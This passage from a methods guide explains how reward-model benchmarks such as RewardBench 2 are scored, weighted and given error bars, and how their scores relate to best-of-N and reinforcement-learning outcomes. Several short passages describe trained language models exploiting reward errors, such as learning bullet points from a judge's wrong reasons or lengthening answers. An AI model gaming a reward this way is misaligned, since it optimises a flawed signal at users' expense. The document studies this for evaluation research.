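| Several right answers | Whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and by how much | Depends on the number of answers |

No formula converts pairwise accuracy into best-of-four accuracy. Zhou and Li scored the same responses both ways, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got 70.0% of pairs right but picked the best of four only 49.2% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have scored the best response above all three rejected ones 34% of the time (0.7³). It did better because its errors tended to fall on the same items. In principle, a model that gets 70% of pairs right could pick the best of four anywhere from 10% of the time, if nearly every item has exactly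 one error, to 70% of the time, if the errors all fall on the same 30% of items.

Adjusting for chance doesn't solve the problem, because the same model is 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on pairs but only 32% of the way on groups of four.

Ranking results reported as Kendall's tau are easy to misread as percentages. Without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. On *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models rank responses to detailed instructions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has an average tau of 0.133. That would correspond to ranking about 57% of pairs correctly, slightly better than guessing.

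Tau also gives every swapped pair the same weight. If a model ranks four responses and swaps the top two, its tau is 0.67, the same as if it had swapped the bottom two. Only swapping the top two would change the response that best-of-N selection returns. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a weighted accuracy that penalises larger ranking errors more, but its value depends on how the quality scores are distributed in the test.

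Which model ranks higher can depend on the measure. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which tests reward models on responses about videos, IXC-2.5-Reward scores higher than Skywork-VL-Reward on best-of-N (48.7% to 46.7%) but slightly lower on pairs (74.0% to 74.4%).

*RewardBench 2* combines two checks to score its Ties domain, where questions have several right answers. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose a reward model is asked for a colour of the rainbow and gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8, "blue" 2.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 2.4. It passes the first check but fails the second, because the gap is 0.1 and the spread is 0.5. If "brown" scored 1.5, the model would pass both.

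A Ties score of 81% therefore doesn't mean that a model got 81% of the questions right. The chance level on Ties is also much lower than 25%. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, random scores would put all seven right answers on top once in 120 tries.

### One benchmark, several scoring rules

Even two results on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *RewardBench 2* tests LLM judges in two ways, by asking them to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one from 1 to 10, and publishes the better result. This gives judges two chances at a good score, while ordinary reward models get one. Judges often give several responses the same rating, so a correct response that ties for first place earns one point divided by the number of responses in the tie. A judge that gave every response the same rating would therefore score 25%, the same as guessing.

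*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead split each item into three pairs and left out Ties. It reports 90.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 79.5% in the benchmark's own table. Leaving out Ties explains little of the gap, since the published scores on the other five domains average 80.4% when each item counts equally. Most of the gap probably comes from splitting the items into pairs, though the prompts may also have differed.

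*Open Rubric System* (2026) uses another rule, in which a judge compares the correct response with each of the three wrong ones in both orders. It counts a win only if the correct response beats all three. A *RewardBench 2* result therefore needs a note on which rule produced it.

### How averaging changes the winner

The headline score in *RewardBench 2* is the plain average of six domain scores. The domains differ greatly in size, so this isn't the same as the average over items:

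| Domain | Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Maths | 183 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| Average over domains | | 79.5 | 76.7 |
| Average over items | 1,865 | 80.4 | 83.0 |

Gemini scores 2.8 points higher than QRM if each domain counts equally, but 2.6 points lower if each item does. Its largest leads are in precise instructions and maths, which together make up a third of the domain average but only 18% of the items. QRM's largest lead is in Focus, the domain with the most items.

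Neither average is more correct. The number of items in a domain mostly reflects how many survived the builders' checks, which is a poor reason to give the domain more weight. But equal weights make following an instruction to avoid the letter "u" count as much as getting facts right. Someone choosing a reward model for a particular job should pick weights that suit the job, which is possible only if the builder publishes the domain scores. The last row is also approximate, because it treats the Ties score as a plain accuracy.

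Weighting the categories equally also makes the result noisier. One item on precise instructions moves the headline score about three times as much as one Focus item. Precise instructions and Ties make up 14% of the items but contribute roughly two-thirds of the sampling variance in Gemini's average.

### How precise a score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from all the items the builder might have used. If a model gets a share a of n independent items right, the uncertainty in its score is:

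standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

95% interval = a ± 1.96 × standard error

For a model that scores 40% on the 160 precise-instruction items, the standard error is √(0.24/160), or 3.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 40% ± 7.6 points. That range, from about 32% to 48%, includes the scores of 13 of the 21 leading models in the benchmark's published table. Halving the interval would take four times as many items.

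The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. For a score of 40% on 160 items, the objection makes little difference, because the Wilson interval, a common alternative for small samples, runs from 33% to 48%, close to the formula's range. The formula fails badly when a score is close to 0% or 100% on very few items. A model that got all four legal-correctness pairs in Franzone and colleagues' test set right would score 100% ± 0, but the Wilson interval would run from 51% to 100%.

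LLM judges add another source of noise, because the same judge may give a different verdict on a second run. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of items. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, averaging two runs instead of using one cuts the variance by a third, and adding more runs can cut it by at most two-thirds in total.

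These intervals also don't cover wrong labels, which need the separate correction for label errors.

### Pairs that share a prompt or an annotator

The formula assumes that each item provides independent evidence. Pairs built from one prompt don't, because a reward model that misunderstands the prompt is likely to get several of them wrong. If each prompt has m pairs, and ρ is the correlation between results on pairs from the same prompt, the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision is:

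effective number = total pairs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each of 2,555 sets of answers, for a total of 12,775 pairs. If ρ, the correlation between results on pairs from the same set, were 0.3, these would give about as much information as 5,800 independent pairs, and the correct confidence interval would be 1.5 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

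1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every pair that belongs to each drawn prompt, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling single pairs would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared this with resampling whole contexts, using 1,200 comparisons of research proposals, six from each of 200 contexts. Resampling whole contexts widened the intervals for four language models by 11% to 27%, but the models' order stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions. Miller reports much larger effects, with standard errors 1.9 times as large on a test that repeats each maths question in several languages and three times as large on one that asks many questions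 about each passage.

Pairs labeled by the same annotator also form a group. If a few people supplied most of the labels, their habits affect many pairs at once, and the score might change with different annotators. When each prompt has only one annotator, the builder can resample annotators and keep all the pairs each one judged. When several annotators judge the same prompts, the pairs are grouped by both prompt and annotator, so the builder should resample both together, or at least resample each separately and report the wider interval.

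### Comparing two models

Two models' intervals can overlap even when one is clearly better, because both are scored on the same pairs. Suppose two reward models, A and B, judge 1,000 independent pairs. Both are right on 760, only A on 70, only B on 40, and neither on 130. A's accuracy is 83% and B's is 80%.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests gives a difference of 3.0 ± 3.4 points, which could be luck. But the pairs on which both models were right or both were wrong can't explain why one is ahead. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each item first. With b for the pairs only A got right and c for the pairs only B got right, this gives:

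standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here it is 1.04 points, so the difference is 3.0 ± 2.0 and A is probably better.

From the published domain scores alone, Gemini's lead over QRM in the domain average is about 2.8 ± 3.1 points. If the two models tend to get the same items wrong, the true interval is narrower and might exclude zero, but calculating it requires the result for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page offers such results for 188 models on *RewardBench 2*. *evalci* (2026) provides a software library that calculates paired and grouped intervals, and notes that researchers still mostly report scores without error bars.

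### Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

A precise score may still be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is. *RewardBench 2* first tested its scores against best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers graded the picks. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average grades.

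This is strong evidence that the benchmark measures something useful for selection. The Factuality domain predicted the results best, while Focus and Ties predicted them less well, perhaps because none of the seven tests requires those skills directly. The correlation also depends on the set-up. The 113 models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among the top ten. The researchers had also tried generating the answers with stronger language models, but so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

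Reinforcement learning gave a very different picture. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged the result over nine tests. The language model scored 54.1 before training:

| Reward models | Runs | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the language model, decent | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
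| Same origin, poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same origin, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different origin | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Among the nine decent ones, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference after training. The correlation between the two columns for those nine is about −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

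The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were among the least useful for training the language model. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the language model being trained was Tulu 3 8B SFT. Both come from the same Llama base model but were trained differently afterward. One of the three used the same preference data and settings as two of the Tulu-based reward models. It scored about ten points higher than those two on the benchmark, but the language model scored 56.4 after training with it, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 with the other two.

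That comparison is convincing evidence that origin matters, though it involves only one language model and three mismatched reward models. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which could hide damage that appeared later in training. They advise copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model.

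### Why equal scores can lead to different training

Lai and colleagues compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by no more than 0.6 points on each of three preference tests. They then used each judge to train the same language model. Rewards rose in both runs, but the language model kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got worse with RRM-32B.

The judges' written reasons may explain the difference. On HelpSteer3-Preference, RRM-32B's reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 59% of the cases where it picked the right response, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge might, for example, correctly pick a comforting reply because it uses bullet points. The test still counts that choice as correct, but a language model trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to produce bullet points.

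Across the judges used for training, accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated at only 0.38 with the final result, while a score that also required the right reason correlated at 0.92. With only about seven judges, the first figure could easily be due to chance. The second is more impressive, but the researchers had trained some of the judges to give matching reasons, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the test's reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them.

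Ordinary reward models, which give no reasons, can have the same weakness. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained language models with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better result. Training with the smallest reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while training with the largest kept their length much more stable.

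Pairwise accuracy counts every error equally, so it can't show which errors will harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that common measures treat any departure from the true reward as harmful, although errors differ in how they affect training. A reward model does no damage by overrating a kind of answer that the language model never writes, but it may ruin the training if it overrates one that the language model can easily write more often.

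### An earlier test with human votes

In September 2024, Frick and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring what people think of the trained models. They had nine reward models score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's scores produced a dataset that paired the top-scoring response to each prompt, as the chosen one, with another response as the rejected one. They used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each of the nine datasets, put the copies on Chatbot Arena anonymously, and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

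The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama, so voters would prefer the copy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, including the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the group. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results, so they were no help in choosing among these reward models.

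Scores on Preference Proxy Evaluations predicted the outcome much better, with a correlation of 0.77. Simple accuracy on the human-vote pairs was the best predictor. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 language models in the right order predicted almost nothing, though they might seem closer to the final goal. A reward model's weakest categories also predicted the outcome better than its average, possibly because training can exploit any weak spot. This is another reason to publish scores by domain.

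With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and categories, so some of them would have looked good by luck. The test pairs and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena users, which should help the human-vote pairs predict those votes. DPO uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of responses, so the language model has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than in PPO.

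The later PPO runs suggest the result doesn't hold for every kind of training. On the same human-vote pairs, a Llama-based reward model and a Tulu-based one both scored 63.5%, but the language model ended at 56.4 with the first and 59.5 with the second.

### What to publish

A builder should release the following with a test set and its results:

- **Criteria:** the full instructions to annotators or judges, including how to rank criteria that conflict.
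- **Judgments:** the number per pair, each verdict with an anonymous annotator identifier, and agreement before and after dropping any outliers.
- **Ties:** whether annotators could declare one, how many did, and how the scoring rule treats equal scores from a model.
- **Removals:** the number of pairs before and after each filter, the reason for each removal, and the removed pairs themselves where possible.
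- **Split:** whether the builder divided the data by pair, prompt, annotator, response model, date or source.
- **Overlap:** which datasets the builder searched, the matching method, and the number of matches on both the training and test sides.
- **Label error:** an estimated rate from a random sample, with its interval and a description of who checked the labels.
- **Format:** the scoring rule, its chance level, and the prompts and number of runs for LLM judges.
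- **Scores:** a result for each domain with the number of items, the number of prompts and a 95% interval, followed by any average and its weights.
- **Item-level results:** each model's score or verdict on each response, so that others can compare models pair by pair or apply different weights.
- **Evidence of usefulness:** any test against best-of-N selection or training, with the number of reward models, the language model and the training method.
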